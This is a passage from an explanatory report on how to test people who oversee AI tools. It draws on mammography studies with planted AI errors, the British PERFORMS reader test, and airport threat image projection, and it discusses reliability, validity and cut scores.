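That figure is high enough for many uses, but it applies to the total score, not to resistance to wrong advice. The total also reflects general reasoning, with which it correlated at 0.46. Its correlation of 0.41 with a separate test of workplace decisions in the same session is encouraging, though nobody compared it with performance at work. The total score's standard error is about two scenarios, so an employee who gets 12 right could easily have a true score of 9 or 15. Mizrak and colleagues want replication before anyone uses the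 test for consequential decisions.

### Choosing the errors and the clean cases

The ten correct suggestions in Cologne stood in for the experience a radiologist would have with a real tool. If she takes the test on her own hospital's system, she already has that experience. On an unfamiliar system, every candidate should get the same opening run of correct suggestions, since a reader who meets a mistake on the second case may distrust everything that follows. *Interacting with fallible AI* extends this design with an unaided session, followed by a session with AI advice that has phases before, during and after the errors. The last phase can show whether someone who noticed the AI's mistakes goes back to accepting its good advice.

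The experiments made the AI wrong in 30% of cases in Cologne and Milan and 47% in Nottingham, far more often than a deployed tool would be. A high rate shortens the test, since including 12 errors at a 5% rate would take 240 cases. But *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* warns that test sets with many cancers may make readers more vigilant, and recommends treating the results as comparisons rather than as estimates for real screening. Likewise, a score from such a test could rank readers who took it under the same conditions, but it might not predict how many errors they would catch at work, where errors are rare.

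Planted errors also have to be neither too obvious nor too hard to spot. The Milan researchers shifted the advice by one category to keep it plausible. Mizrak and colleagues tested 30 scenarios on 120 employees and dropped six, partly because some distinguished poorly between people or were hard to interpret. A hospital could test its planted errors the same way, and should also have people read the mammograms without advice to see how hard they are.

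The Nottingham approach is to collect the tool's own failures, so the test contains only mistakes the tool really makes. Finding enough of them takes work, though a hospital might have to do some of it anyway. In an editorial quoted in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026), the radiologist Paola Clauser recommends that each institution regularly check its AI on a separate set of local cases. The mistakes found in these checks could go into the test.

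Each wrong suggestion needs a matched clean case, a similar scan on which the AI is right. Without one, a tester cannot tell whether a reader rejected the wrong advice because she saw the fault or because she distrusts the AI on all scans of that kind. The best match is the same scan with different advice. Half the candidates see it with the right category and half with the wrong one, and the two groups swap on the next scan. To measure how well readers do without the AI, British hospitals could use the national test that their mammogram readers already take.

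Candidates also need to see the same number of wrong AI suggestions. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) gave each radiographer three X-ray examinations chosen at random from a pool of 21, and the AI was wrong on nine of the 21. About one participant in six would by chance see no wrong advice, and one in 16 would see only wrong advice. This variation is acceptable when estimating a group average, but it makes the scores useless for comparing two people.

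Finally, the tester has to record the decision that affects the patient. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes trainee radiologists who saw wrong AI estimates of cancer risk. In 19% of the cases where they chose the right BI-RADS category, they still changed their plan for the patient to match the wrong estimate. Scoring only the category would have counted these cases as successes.

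### Gaze, speed and stated reasons

Records of how a reader worked, such as eye-tracking data, can help explain her mistakes. If she never looked at a tumour, she needs practice in searching the whole image. If she looked at it for three seconds and moved on, the problem is more likely to be her judgement or her willingness to contradict the AI.

Such records are a much weaker basis for a score. When Taib and colleagues tracked their readers' eyes, the number of fixations, or pauses of the gaze, fell from 0.47 to 0.44 per second on the cancers that the AI had missed, a difference of less than one fixation over a 25-second reading. The researchers report that only wrong AI suggestions changed how readers looked at the images. But when the AI marks nothing, a reader cannot tell whether it has missed a cancer or correctly found none. If the lack of a mark made her search less, she should also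 have searched less on images of healthy women, and the study had only six healthy women whom the AI had left unmarked, probably too few to show this.

AI can also change a reader's gaze for the better. RSNA's *AI spots more lesions on mammograms* describes an experiment with 12 radiologists and 150 mammography examinations. With AI support, the radiologists spent more time on regions that contained real lesions, and their overall accuracy rose. They also spent less time on the rest of the breast, according to AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*. Searching less widely saves effort when the AI has marked the right place, but it is dangerous when the cancer is somewhere else. An examiner who penalised narrow searching on every case would therefore mark down some readers who were using the tool well.

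Speed is just as ambiguous. In the Turkish test, correct answers were about 6% faster than wrong ones, so accepting advice quickly doesn't necessarily mean that someone failed to check it. Very short times are more informative, because a radiologist who accepts a reading before the full image has loaded cannot have checked it, even if the reading is right.

Testers can also ask why a reader changed her mind. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists sometimes changed a category because the AI pointed out something they had overlooked, and sometimes because they trusted it more than themselves. When they changed only their confidence, trust in the AI was the main reason. A reader may reach the right category either way, but she has checked the AI's work only if she looked again. The answers are useful for coaching,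 though a candidate who knows which reason sounds better can easily give it.

### Telling people afterwards

The Cologne radiologists believed they were using a real AI, and those in Milan did not know that the researchers had altered the AI's advice. Telling them everything beforehand would have put them on their guard. After the test, the tester should first ask each person whether she suspected anything, because a reader who guessed that some advice was false was tested under different conditions from one who did not. The tester should then reveal every planted error and the correct reading.

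This is fair to the reader and also protects patients. In the experiment by Rainey and colleagues, the AI was wrong on nine of 21 examinations, and participants' trust in it fell between the beginning and the end. A radiologist who leaves a test believing that her hospital's tool is wrong on three mammograms in ten may reject its correct readings when she returns to work. She needs to know that the tester created or selected the errors, and how often the tool is wrong in ordinary use.

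The same deception will not work for long in a test that a hospital repeats every year, because the first candidates will tell their colleagues. The hospital could instead announce that some of the advice will be wrong, without revealing how much or on which cases. The scores would measure how well candidates catch the AI's mistakes when they are looking for them.

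## The national test of British mammogram readers: do results predict performance at work?

Britain has tested its mammogram readers since 1991 and keeps records of the cancers they find and miss at work. Researchers can therefore check whether people who score well on a test of finding rare problems also find them on the job, which they could not do in the experiments with AI advice. This is the extrapolation step in Kane's validity argument. The readers take the test without AI and know they are being tested, but anyone who wants to certify overseers of AI will also have to establish whether test scores predict performance at work.

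### How PERFORMS works

The test is called PERFORMS (Personal Performance in Mammographic Screening). Everyone who reads mammograms for the NHS Breast Screening Programme must take "PERFORMS or equivalent", according to *Implementing remote image reading in the NHS Breast Screening Programme*. These readers include radiologists, radiographers and other specialists.

Each set has 60 cases, and the organisers usually issue two sets a year. Readers view the mammograms on their own hospital's workstation, decide for each breast whether the woman should come back for further tests, and enter their decisions on a website. According to *A comparison of breast screening performance based on a standardised test* (Michalopoulou, Pugalenthi and colleagues, 2023), a panel of ten radiologists, each with more than 20 years' experience, vets the cases, which are deliberately difficult. The answer key is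 based mostly on what happened to the patients. A biopsy confirmed every malignant and benign case, and a normal case qualifies only if the woman's next mammogram, three years later, was also normal.

Readers see how they did on each case as soon as they finish. Once everyone has taken part, PERFORMS also sends them an anonymous comparison with their colleagues. In the sets from 2015 to 2022, the average reader in England detected 89.6% of the breasts with cancer and cleared 82.7% of those that needed no recall.

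A reader whose score is far below everyone else's counts as an outlier. The organisers tell her and the regional quality assurance office, and offer her a review of her practice or more training. The score is only part of the evidence about her. *Guidance for radiology and advanced radiographic practice in the NHS Breast Screening Programme* says test results should be compared with "real life" data every year. Her annual appraisal covers her recall rate, her detection rate and the cancers she missed but a colleague found.

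### Two large comparisons with screening records

Two people read each mammogram in the NHS programme. Researchers compared the test results of 452 readers with their records as first reader from 2013 to 2016. Each had completed at least five test sets and read at least 4,500 mammograms as first reader.

| Measure | Correlation between test and work |
|---|---|
| Cancers detected | 0.18 |
| Women recalled | 0.15 |
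| Share of recalled women who had cancer | 0.26 |

These three correlations are probably not due to chance, but all are weak. The highest accounts for only 7% of the variation in readers' performance at work.

The researchers also looked at the 56 readers who had been outliers on at least one set. At work, these readers found 7.2 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 7.9 for the rest, and 14% of the women they recalled had cancer, compared with 17%. For a first reader who sees 1,500 women's mammograms a year, the gap in detection is about one cancer a year. The difference between the groups is real, but they overlapped almost completely. One outlier found 11.0 cancers per 1,000 women, while the reader with the lowest rate, 2.2, had never been an outlier. If you picked one outlier and one other reader at random, the outlier would have the lower detection rate only about 63% of the time.

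Chen, James and colleagues (2021), in *The relationship between missed breast cancers on mammography in a test-set based assessment scheme*, used a measure closer to what an overseer's employer would want to know. For 536 readers, they counted the cancers each had missed as first reader but the second reader had caught, and compared this with the cancers the same person missed in PERFORMS over three years. The correlation was 0.228. Chen and colleagues conclude that the test "accurately reflects" performance at work, but this is too strong, because the test score accounts for only about 5% of the variation. They found no significant difference in missed cancers between readers who met the NHS target of 1,500 first reads a year and those who did not, so the number of cases a person has read may be no better a guide.

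The measure of misses at work also depends on the second reader. A cancer that both readers overlook does not count against either of them, so a reader with an inattentive partner will appear to miss fewer cancers than she does.

### Smaller studies in Britain, Australia and the United States

Some smaller studies found stronger relationships. *The relationship between real life breast screening and an annual self assessment scheme* (Scott, Evans and colleagues, 2009) compared PERFORMS results for 39 readers with a year of screening records in one NHS region, and reported correlations of 0.29 to 0.41.

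Australia has a similar scheme called BREAST, whose test sets typically contain 60 cases, about 20 of them with cancer. Soh, Lee and colleagues (2015), in *Certain performance values arising from mammographic test set readings correlate well with clinical audit*, gave 20 radiologists one such set and compared the results with two years of their clinical records. Radiologists who located more of the cancers in the test tended to have higher sensitivity at work, with a correlation of 0.57. Specificity in the test was not significantly related to any measure of performance at work.

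In a study of 20 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.44 to be statistically significant. Any significant correlation in such a study will therefore look large, even if the true correlation is no higher than in England.

American results are less encouraging. Miglioretti, Ichikawa and colleagues (2017), in *Correlation Between Screening Mammography Interpretive Performance on a Test Set and Performance in Clinical Practice*, gave each of 83 radiologists one of four sets of 109 mammograms, and 48 of them read a fifth set two years later. Some sets included 15 women with cancer and others included 30.

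| Test sets | Correlation for sensitivity (95% interval) | Correlation for specificity (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 cancers | −0.13 (−0.49 to 0.27) | 0.05 (−0.28 to 0.37) |
| 15 cancers | 0.21 (−0.06 to 0.46) | 0.24 (0.04 to 0.42) |
| 15 cancers, harder to detect | 0.37 (0.04 to 0.62) | 0.28 (0.05 to 0.48) |

Miglioretti and colleagues conclude that a test reflects practice better when its cancers are few and hard to find. This is plausible because such a test is more like real screening. But they calculated 30 correlations from overlapping groups of radiologists, and the highest, 0.46, came from only 36 people, so the pattern needs confirmation. They also summarise an earlier American study of 27 radiologists, which found a correlation of 0.41 for specificity and no evidence of one for sensitivity. The Australian result was the reverse, which would be unsurprising if small samples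 cause much of the disagreement.

### Why a useful test can show a weak correlation

The correlation between test scores and job performance depends on how well researchers can measure job performance. An English reader who does the minimum of 4,500 first reads in three years will find about 35 cancers. If chance alone determined how many cancers she saw and how many she spotted, her detection rate would vary with a standard deviation of about 1.3 per 1,000 women. The standard deviation among the 452 readers was 1.55. Many of them read more than the minimum, which reduces the role of chance, but a large part of the differences between readers' rates must still be noise. Missed cancers are rarer than detected ones, so counts of them are probably noisier.

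The American records were worse. The radiologists whose sensitivity Miglioretti and colleagues could estimate had read an average of 26 mammograms with cancer in the three years before the first test. A radiologist who caught 23 of 26 cancers has a sensitivity of 88%, with a 95% confidence interval from 71% to 96%. That interval covers most of the range between the best and worst radiologists in the study, so even a perfect test could not correlate strongly with such records.

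The people in these studies had also been selected. NHS readers have specialist training and read thousands of mammograms a year, and PERFORMS discourages trainees from taking part because they would "inevitably score poorly". Removing the weakest people lowers the correlation between test scores and performance at work, even if the test is just as good. If the correlation were 0.5 among all candidates and only the top-scoring half were hired, it would be about 0.33 among those hired. PERFORMS scores do differ between groups with a larger gap in experience. In Chen (2016), *How new readers perform as compared to more experienced readers*, 59 new readers detected 72% of the cancers in a set and 726 experienced readers detected 86%.

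Finally, people may read differently when they know that no patient depends on the answer. The review *Assessing reader performance in radiology, an imperfect science* lists reasons why a test may not match clinical work: scrutiny, artificial surroundings, oversimplified answers and the proportion of abnormal cases. At work, recalling a healthy woman frightens her and takes up a clinic appointment. In PERFORMS it does neither, which may be why recall had the weakest correlation in the English data.

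Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013), in *Screening Mammography*, tested this by asking ten Australian readers to reread 200 mammograms they had already reported at work. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, their test answers agreed with their original reports at 0.72 to 0.73 when earlier images were available for comparison, as they would be in the clinic. Five other readers took the same test twice, and their two sets of answers agreed at 0.77. The test setting therefore changed readers' decisions only slightly more than their ordinary inconsistency would.

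Sensitivity appeared higher in the test, but the choice of cases could explain this. The researchers aimed to include ten cancers that each reader had caught and ten that she had missed, which set her original sensitivity on these cases at around 50%. A reader who normally catches 70% of such cancers would be expected to do better the second time without trying harder.

### Correcting for noise

If researchers know how reliable two measures are, they can estimate how strongly the underlying abilities would correlate without measurement noise:

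corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of the test × reliability of the work record)

If the test had a reliability of 0.6 and the record of missed cancers had a reliability of 0.4, the observed correlation of 0.228, corrected for unreliability, would be 0.228 / √(0.6 × 0.4), or about 0.47.

Both reliabilities are reasonable assumptions. A rough calculation from the averages and spreads that Michalopoulou and colleagues published gives single PERFORMS sets a reliability of between 0.4 and 0.7 for cancer detection. But the comparison with missed cancers covered three years of testing, and several sets together are more reliable than one. If the test's reliability were 0.9, the corrected correlation would be only 0.38. Sampling error adds uncertainty too, since the 95% confidence interval for the observed correlation runs from about 0.15 to 0.31. Dividing both ends by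 the same √0.24 gives 0.30 to 0.63.

The corrected correlation suggests that PERFORMS measures something that matters at work. It cannot justify failing an individual reader, because the correction removes the effect of noise from the correlation but not from her score, which is the only score the examiner has.

For that decision, the examiner cares about the reader's true performance at work, so it makes sense to correct only for the noise in the work record. This gives a correlation of 0.228 / √0.4, or 0.36. If both measures follow a bell curve, a reader in the bottom tenth on the test has about a 25% chance of truly being in the bottom tenth at work. That is two and a half times the usual risk and a good reason to look at her recent cases, but she also has about a 25% chance of being better than average at work.

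### Choosing a cut score

PERFORMS sets its cut score by comparing readers with each other. The organisers take the score that a quarter of readers fall below and subtract one and a half times the interquartile range, which is the spread of the middle half of scores. If everyone does about equally well, nobody is an outlier, unlike under a rule that fails the bottom 5% every year.

The rule depends heavily on who else takes the test. In *Breast imaging readers' performance in the PERFORMS test-set based assessment scheme*, Michalopoulou, Darker and colleagues gave a shorter set to 110 readers from six countries. The middle half detected between 61.1% and 88.9% of the cancers, so the cut score was 61.1 − 1.5 × 27.8, or 19.4%. The set had 18 breasts with cancer, so a reader had to miss at least 15 of them to count as an outlier. Three readers fell below the cut score, and some of those above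 it may also have performed too poorly for any hospital to want to employ them.

A hospital with a dozen overseers could hardly use this method. Dong, Chen and colleagues (2012) found in *A potential method to identify poor breast screening performance* that the results of about 25 readers were enough to approximate the national cut score, and that larger groups gave better estimates.

The main alternative is to ask experts what a barely competent person should be able to do. In the Angoff method, each judge estimates the chance that such a person would get each item right. For a test with 20 planted AI errors, the judges might say 90% for a large bleed that the tool missed and 40% for a faint one. If their estimates average 70% across the test, the cut score is 14 out of 20.

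This better fits a legal duty such as Article 26 of the EU's AI Act, since "necessary competence" does not depend on how good one's colleagues are. But judges often disagree, and a judge who can see the answer may underestimate how hard an error is to find. Trying the items on real overseers first and showing the judges the results would help.

Either method is better than keeping one pass mark for every set. The average detection rate in PERFORMS was 85.0% in 2019 and 94.9% in 2020, so with a fixed mark of 85%, a large share of readers would have failed in 2019 and few in 2020. Readers also cleared fewer healthy breasts in 2020 than in most years. Michalopoulou and colleagues think that a lack of practice during the COVID-19 lockdown made readers recall cases too readily, but the 2020 cases also differed from those in other years, which could explain part of the change. Repeating some cases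 between years would help to separate these explanations, although readers might remember the feedback.

Wherever the pass mark is set, some weak readers will pass and some good ones will fail, and the right balance depends on what happens to those who fail. With a 25% chance that a low scorer is weak, acting on her score is worthwhile if overlooking a weak reader does more than three times as much harm as acting against an adequate one. Extra training easily meets that condition, because it takes an adequate reader a few hours, while overlooking a weak one could lead to a patient's death. Suspension may not meet it, because Britain has long been short of radiologists, and if an adequate reader stops work, somebody else has to read several thousand more mammograms a year.

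A low score should therefore lead to a closer look before any more serious action. Michalopoulou and colleagues likewise treat it as a reason to investigate further, not necessarily as a sign of poor practice. About one in eight of the 452 English readers was an outlier at least once in three years, so a single bad result is fairly common. A second test set and a review of recent cases would separate many of the unlucky readers from the weak ones.

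The NHS can be patient because a second person reads every mammogram. Nobody checks the work of an overseer who is the last check on an AI, so a hospital might reasonably take her off that duty while it investigates.

### Testing readers who use AI

PERFORMS has begun to test AI, but not people using it. According to AuntMinnie's *AI on par with breast radiologists for reading test cases*, a commercial AI did about as well as human readers on PERFORMS cases, and the researchers suggested using such schemes to check AI regularly. *Evaluation of a digital breast tomosynthesis cancer detection AI* compares another system with 88 readers on 75 three-dimensional mammograms. In both studies the AI read the cases by itself. No published round of the routine test has given human readers AI support, although Taib and colleagues tried this with ten NHS readers in their automation bias experiment.

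The scheme already has much of what such a round would need. It has cases with known outcomes, a way to deliver them to every screening centre and unaided scores for the same people. It also has enough readers to give half of them right and half of them wrong AI advice on the same case. The organisers have redesigned the test for a particular purpose before. In October 2021 they issued an optional set aimed at unnecessary recalls, which 409 readers took, as Chen, James and colleagues (2023) report in *Can a specificity-focused PERFORMS case set affect the performance of breast screening readers?*

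The organisers would have to attach an AI's marks and scores to every case, and choose which AI product to use. If hospitals buy different products or set different thresholds for showing a mark, a single national version would be unfamiliar to many readers. The organisers would also have to score readers separately on the cancers that the AI misses, because a reader who catches most cancers overall could still miss nearly all of those.

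A set of sixty cases is too small to measure how often a reader catches cancers the AI missed. If each set had 21 cancers and the AI missed five of them, a reader would see about 30 such misses over three years, at two sets a year. If she caught 20 of them, the 95% confidence interval for her catch rate would run from 49% to 81%. Longer sets or more cases on which the AI is wrong would help, but the airport X-ray research shows that people search differently when targets are common.

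The NHS would also have to decide which job to test. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (2026) examines a system in which AI replaces the second human reader and people settle the cases that need arbitration, with 22 readers arbitrating 8,732 cases in the study. An arbitrator already knows that a case is in dispute, whereas a reader who sees the AI's marks from the start has to notice that something is wrong. A good score at one task may therefore not predict much about performance at the other.

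Replacing the second reader with an AI would also weaken the evidence used to validate the test. Chen and colleagues could count a reader's misses because another person had found those cancers. A cancer that both the AI and the first reader miss will go unrecorded until the woman develops symptoms or returns for her next screening. To find out whether test scores predict oversight at work, the programme would have to keep the AI's output and the reader's decision for every woman, and link both to cancers diagnosed years later. It could get earlier results by having a second person read a random sample of the mammograms without seeing the AI's output.

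## Fake threats at airport X-ray: testing people who do not know which case is the test

Mammogram readers know when they are taking PERFORMS, and may read more carefully than usual. Airport screeners, who search X-ray images of bags for weapons and bombs, take many of their tests during normal work. Software sometimes inserts a fake weapon into the image of a passenger's bag, and the screener learns that it was fake only after responding or running out of time. Airports call this threat image projection (TIP). In *One year later*, Schwaninger and Wales trace its principles to a 1964 discussion of radar monitors and industrial inspectors.

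### From insertion to log entry

In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues describe the procedure at a European airport. The screener logs in with her own ID and usually watches the X-ray monitor for about 20 minutes before moving to another position. For about 3% of bags, the software projects a fake threat from its library onto a random part of the image. If the screener suspects a prohibited item, she presses a button, and a message immediately tells her whether the software had inserted a fake. If it had, the log records a hit, and she must inspect the same bag again without the fake. If it had not, staff search the bag by hand or test it for traces of explosives. If a bag has a fake and she does not press the button in time, a message tells her she missed it, and the log records a miss.

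Screeners know that the system monitors them, but not which bag is the test. TIP therefore tests them at Miller's top level, "does", while the tester still knows the right answer. It also puts no passenger at risk, because there is no real weapon in the bag.

The European Commission's *EC Regulation 2015/1998* (2015) specifies how TIP must work and what its library must contain. According to Buser and colleagues, the EU requires extra training for screeners whose TIP results fall below a threshold, and some airports also reward or penalise screeners for their results. Britain controls the library centrally, and the Department for Transport publishes the approved version in *Threat image projection (TIP) library software*.

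### How many fakes one score needs

*Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) checked whether screeners who caught more fake threats on even days also caught more on odd days.

| | Cabin baggage | Hold baggage |
|---|---|---|
| Screeners | 333 | 74 |
| Fakes | 1 per 50 bags | 1 per 30 bags |
| Correlation, one month of data | 0.19 | 0.70 |
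| Correlation, all data | 0.33 (7 months) | 0.94 (16 months) |

Each correlation compares two halves of the data, so it understates the reliability of the whole. The Spearman-Brown formula raises the 0.33 to about 0.50, which is still too low for judging individuals. One likely reason is that the cabin fakes were so easy that nearly everyone caught nearly all of them. Another is that the software placed them at random, so one screener might see a knife in a half-empty bag while another saw the same knife behind a laptop. The hold baggage system used complete images of bags, each with the bomb in a fixed position. Experts had chosen these bags to cover eight levels of difficulty.

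Even for hold baggage, hit rates from the first eight months correlated at only 0.75 with those from the next eight. A score that accurately measures performance in one period can be a weaker predictor of performance in the next, so a certificate based on it should expire.

Buser and colleagues had much more data, with 1.2 million fake threats shown to 728 cabin screeners over four years. The Spearman-Brown formula closely predicted how reliability rose with the number of fakes.

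| Reliability wanted | Fakes needed, first half-year | Fakes needed, eighth half-year | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 93 | 189 | 125 |
| 0.8 | 159 | 324 | 214 |
| 0.9 | 357 | 728 | 481 |

Buser and colleagues recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 when a score has consequences for the screener. At this airport's rate of insertion, a screener sees 214 fakes in about 7,400 bags. The average screener saw 345 fakes in six months, which was usually enough, but in the last half-year 82% of screeners saw too few for a reliability of 0.8 and nobody saw enough for 0.9. A screener who catches 85 of 100 fakes has a 95% confidence interval from 77% to 91%, so her true detection rate could be above or below many plausible pass marks.

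### When the library wears out

The airport needed twice as many fakes by the end because screeners' scores had become so similar. The average hit rate had risen above 90%, leaving little room for differences between people. Buser and colleagues could not tell whether screeners had become better at finding weapons or had learned to recognize the pictures.

Screeners could plausibly have learned the pictures. Each of the airport's two types of X-ray machine had a library of about 1,000 images, showing each threat from four angles, and the airport replaced at least 10% of the images a year. A screener who saw the average number of fakes throughout the four years would have seen each threat about five times. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing more images, especially the easy ones, when the average hit rate approaches 90%. An airport could also compare hit rates on new and old images of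 similar difficulty. If screeners do much better on the old ones, they have probably memorised them.

Some fakes also contain clues that they are fake. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025), 83 screeners searched images from a real airport's TIP system. In about one image in six, the fake lay at an odd angle to everything else, such as a crooked bomb in a tray where the laptop, watch and belt were all straight. Screeners found these fakes more easily. Riz à Porta and colleagues estimate that without this clue, the airport's miss rate would rise from 11.7% to 12.8%. The average effect is small, but a screener who has learned to look for crooked objects could benefit more from the clue than her colleagues.

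### Fake weapons and smuggled ones

Airports also run covert tests, in which someone tries to carry a prohibited item through the checkpoint. Buser and colleagues compared TIP results with nearly 1,200 such tests, all involving the X-ray. Screeners caught 79% of the items. A screener whose TIP hit rate was one standard deviation higher had about 1.46 times the odds of catching the item. If an average screener catches 79%, a screener one standard deviation above average would catch roughly 85%, and one a standard deviation below would catch roughly 72%.

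This is useful evidence of validity, but it comes from one airport, and the TIP results included fakes from the six months after each covert test as well as the six months before. An earlier study that Buser and colleagues cite found a correlation of 0.31 in one dataset and none in another. Screeners also caught a larger share of the fakes than of the smuggled items, so a TIP score of 90% does not mean a screener would find 90% of real weapons.

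Covert tests are more realistic than TIP and can cover hand searches and pat-downs, but they are far too rare to score individuals. The screeners in the comparison averaged 2.5 tests each over four years. Someone who catches 79% of smuggled items would fail at least one of three tests about half the time.

### The false alarms that TIP cannot score

Cabin TIP measures hits but not false alarms. When a screener stops a bag that contains no fake, the software records the alarm but not whether she was right. She may have found a real knife, or more often a bottle of liquid over the limit. In Hofer and Schwaninger's cabin data, screeners stopped between 0% and 19% of the bags that contained no fake. Someone who stops nearly one in five of these bags will have a higher hit rate in the log than an equally skilled colleague who stops hardly any.

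Hold baggage systems can solve this problem because the screener usually cannot see the real bags or their owners, so the software can show her an entirely fictional bag. Some of these bags can be harmless, and stopping one counts as a false alarm. For cabin baggage, Hofer and Schwaninger suggest recording real finds separately and subtracting them from the alarms.

### The prevalence effect

People miss more targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, untrained people can miss 40% or more of the targets when no more than 10% of images contain one. The paper also cites miss rates as high as 95% for baggage screeners, but without a comparison with common targets, it is impossible to tell how much of that figure is due to rarity.

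Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes an experiment in which Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues made that comparison with newly trained screeners. The screeners searched five sets of bags for guns, knives and bombs. Threats were rare in every set except the fourth. Screeners did better on that set, and some of the improvement lasted into the fifth, although practice could explain part of that.

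Much of the effect comes from people raising their criterion, which means they need stronger evidence before they report a target. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that when targets are rare, hits and false alarms both fall and people declare images clear sooner. They also look at fewer objects, so they never see some targets.

If Ames raised her criterion from 0.22 to 1.0 and her *d′* stayed the same, she would catch 52% of the CT tool's wrong readings instead of 80%. A test in which errors are common could therefore greatly overstate how many errors she would catch on a ward.

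TIP reduces this problem but does not remove it. Real bombs are so rare that most screeners will never see one, whereas fakes and covert tests raise the share of bags with a threat to about 2–4%. A screener's hit rate measures her performance when threats are that frequent, and she might soon do worse if the airport switched TIP off. Airports use TIP partly to keep screeners alert, so the insertions change the vigilance they are used to measure. That is acceptable while the insertions continue, but a score from one month of insertions is a much weaker guide to performance in the eleven months without them.

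Other ways of countering the effect have mostly failed. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven in the laboratory, including forcing people to slow down and having them search in pairs. Only one improved the detection of rare targets, which was to give people bursts of searches with frequent targets and feedback, and it also increased false alarms.

### Screeners with an automated bomb detector

At many airports, software also searches for explosives and puts a red frame around anything suspicious. In some countries, the screener then decides whether the alarm is right, and so oversees an automated system. Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger (2020), in *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance*, tested 122 screeners with three simulated versions of such a detector. CASRA's *Science & Security* (2021), a newsletter from a Swiss centre for security research, gives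 the details.

| Detector | Explosives flagged | Harmless bags flagged | Alarms that were right | Alarms screeners followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 86% | 20% | 30% | 28% |
| Fewer false alarms | 60% | 5% | 50% | 48% |
| Switched on for a quarter of bags | 21% | 5% | 30% | 32% |

Screeners followed alarms about as often as the alarms were right, but they often chose the wrong ones to follow. With the typical detector, they dismissed about half of the true alarms on bare explosives, which have no wires or detonator and look like harmless lumps. Dismissing true alarms is the opposite of automation bias, and researchers call it the cry-wolf effect because people stop believing a system that has raised many false alarms.

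The effect could be worse at a real checkpoint. The published rates imply that 8% or 9% of the test images contained explosives. CASRA puts the share at 1–2% in airports, counting fakes and covert tests. At 1.5%, only about 6% of the typical detector's alarms would be correct, and screeners who adjusted to that rate would dismiss nearly every alarm.

In a later experiment, reported in *Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty*, Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger (2022) hid 16 bombs in laptops and other electronic devices among 384 images. The detector flagged 12 of the bombs and missed the other four. One group of screeners saw the devices in separate trays, and another saw them inside packed bags.

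| | Devices in trays | Devices in bags |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged bombs that screeners dismissed | 42% | 54% |
| Unflagged bombs that screeners missed | 60% | 82% |
| All bombs caught (calculated) | 54% | 39% |
| All bombs caught if staff searched every flagged bag (calculated) | 85% | 80% |

The detector alone would have caught 75%, so the screeners made the combined system worse by dismissing true alarms. Huegli and colleagues recommend sending every flagged bag for a further search instead of letting the screener clear it on screen. Screeners would still look for the bombs that the detector misses. This would mean more searches, since the detector also flagged 9% of images without a bomb.

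Huegli and colleagues attribute the 60% and 82% to overreliance on the detector, but their data do not establish this. A third group searched the trays without a detector and caught less than the 54% of bombs shown in the table, so it missed more than 46%. The four unflagged bombs may also have been harder to see. No group searched the packed bags without a detector.

The answer depends heavily on the bombs used. In a newer experiment, *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems* (Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues, 2025), the detector again flagged 75% of bombs, but screeners caught at least 90% overall, so they must have found at least 60% of the unflagged ones. These bombs were not hidden in electronics, and they appeared in 12% of images instead of 4%. The researchers had also excluded seven screeners with unusually low detection rates, although these are the people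 a test of competence most needs to identify.

In the same experiment, the detector sometimes flagged a harmless object in a bag that had a knife somewhere else. Screeners who got such alarms missed knives more often, by about 8 percentage points, than those whose false alarms all appeared on harmless bags. Similarly, an overseer of the CT tool might correctly dismiss a false bleed and then overlook a skull fracture on the same scan. A tester should include some cases that contain both an AI error and a separate problem.

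Detectors now exist for guns and knives as well. CASRA's *Experiment on how APIDS affect image analysis* (June 2025) announced an eye-tracking study of screeners who use these detectors, with results to follow.

### Planting errors in live AI work

Covert testing needs a lot of cases. If a hospital planted errors in 2% of the CT tool's readings, a radiologist who checks 40 scans a day would need 125 working days to see 100 of them. The method therefore suits people who check hundreds of similar outputs a day, such as content moderators, much better than people who review a few complicated decisions a week. For rare errors, covert testing can still show how a whole department performs.

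The danger of a planted error depends on what happens if the overseer misses it. A fake gun appears only in the X-ray image, so missing it does not make the real bag any less safe. But changing the CT tool's correct "bleed" to "no bleed" removes information that a patient needs. The software would have to restore the correct reading every time, after the radiologist decides and before anyone acts on her report. There is time for this when a recruitment firm can hold a rejection letter for an hour, but not when an emergency department is waiting for a brain scan or an automated insulin pump acts at once. AESIA's advice to keep forced errors in test environments is sound for systems that leave no time for the correction.

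Fictional cases, like the fictional bags in hold screening, are safer. A hospital could add an invented patient's scan to the queue, with a wrong reading from the tool. Nobody would be hurt if the radiologist missed the error, and invented patients with correct readings would show when she wrongly rejects the tool's reading. Each invented patient would need a plausible record and earlier scans, or the radiologist would soon recognise the fakes. The hospital would also have to stop her from ringing the ward about an invented patient, and real patients would wait slightly longer while she read the scan.

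For ordinary cases, the hospital can check for false alarms by taking a random sample of the scans on which the first radiologist overruled the tool and having a second radiologist read them without seeing either opinion. An airport gets a similar check whenever staff open a bag, if they record what they find.

Staff should know that the employer plants errors, roughly how often, and what the results can lead to. Telling them gives away little, because screeners know about TIP and still cannot tell which bag is fake. Knowing may also make staff more careful all the time, which most employers would welcome. Rewards and penalties are harder to justify until a person has seen enough fakes for a reliable score, so a low score after 50 fakes is a reason to offer practice rather than cut someone's pay.

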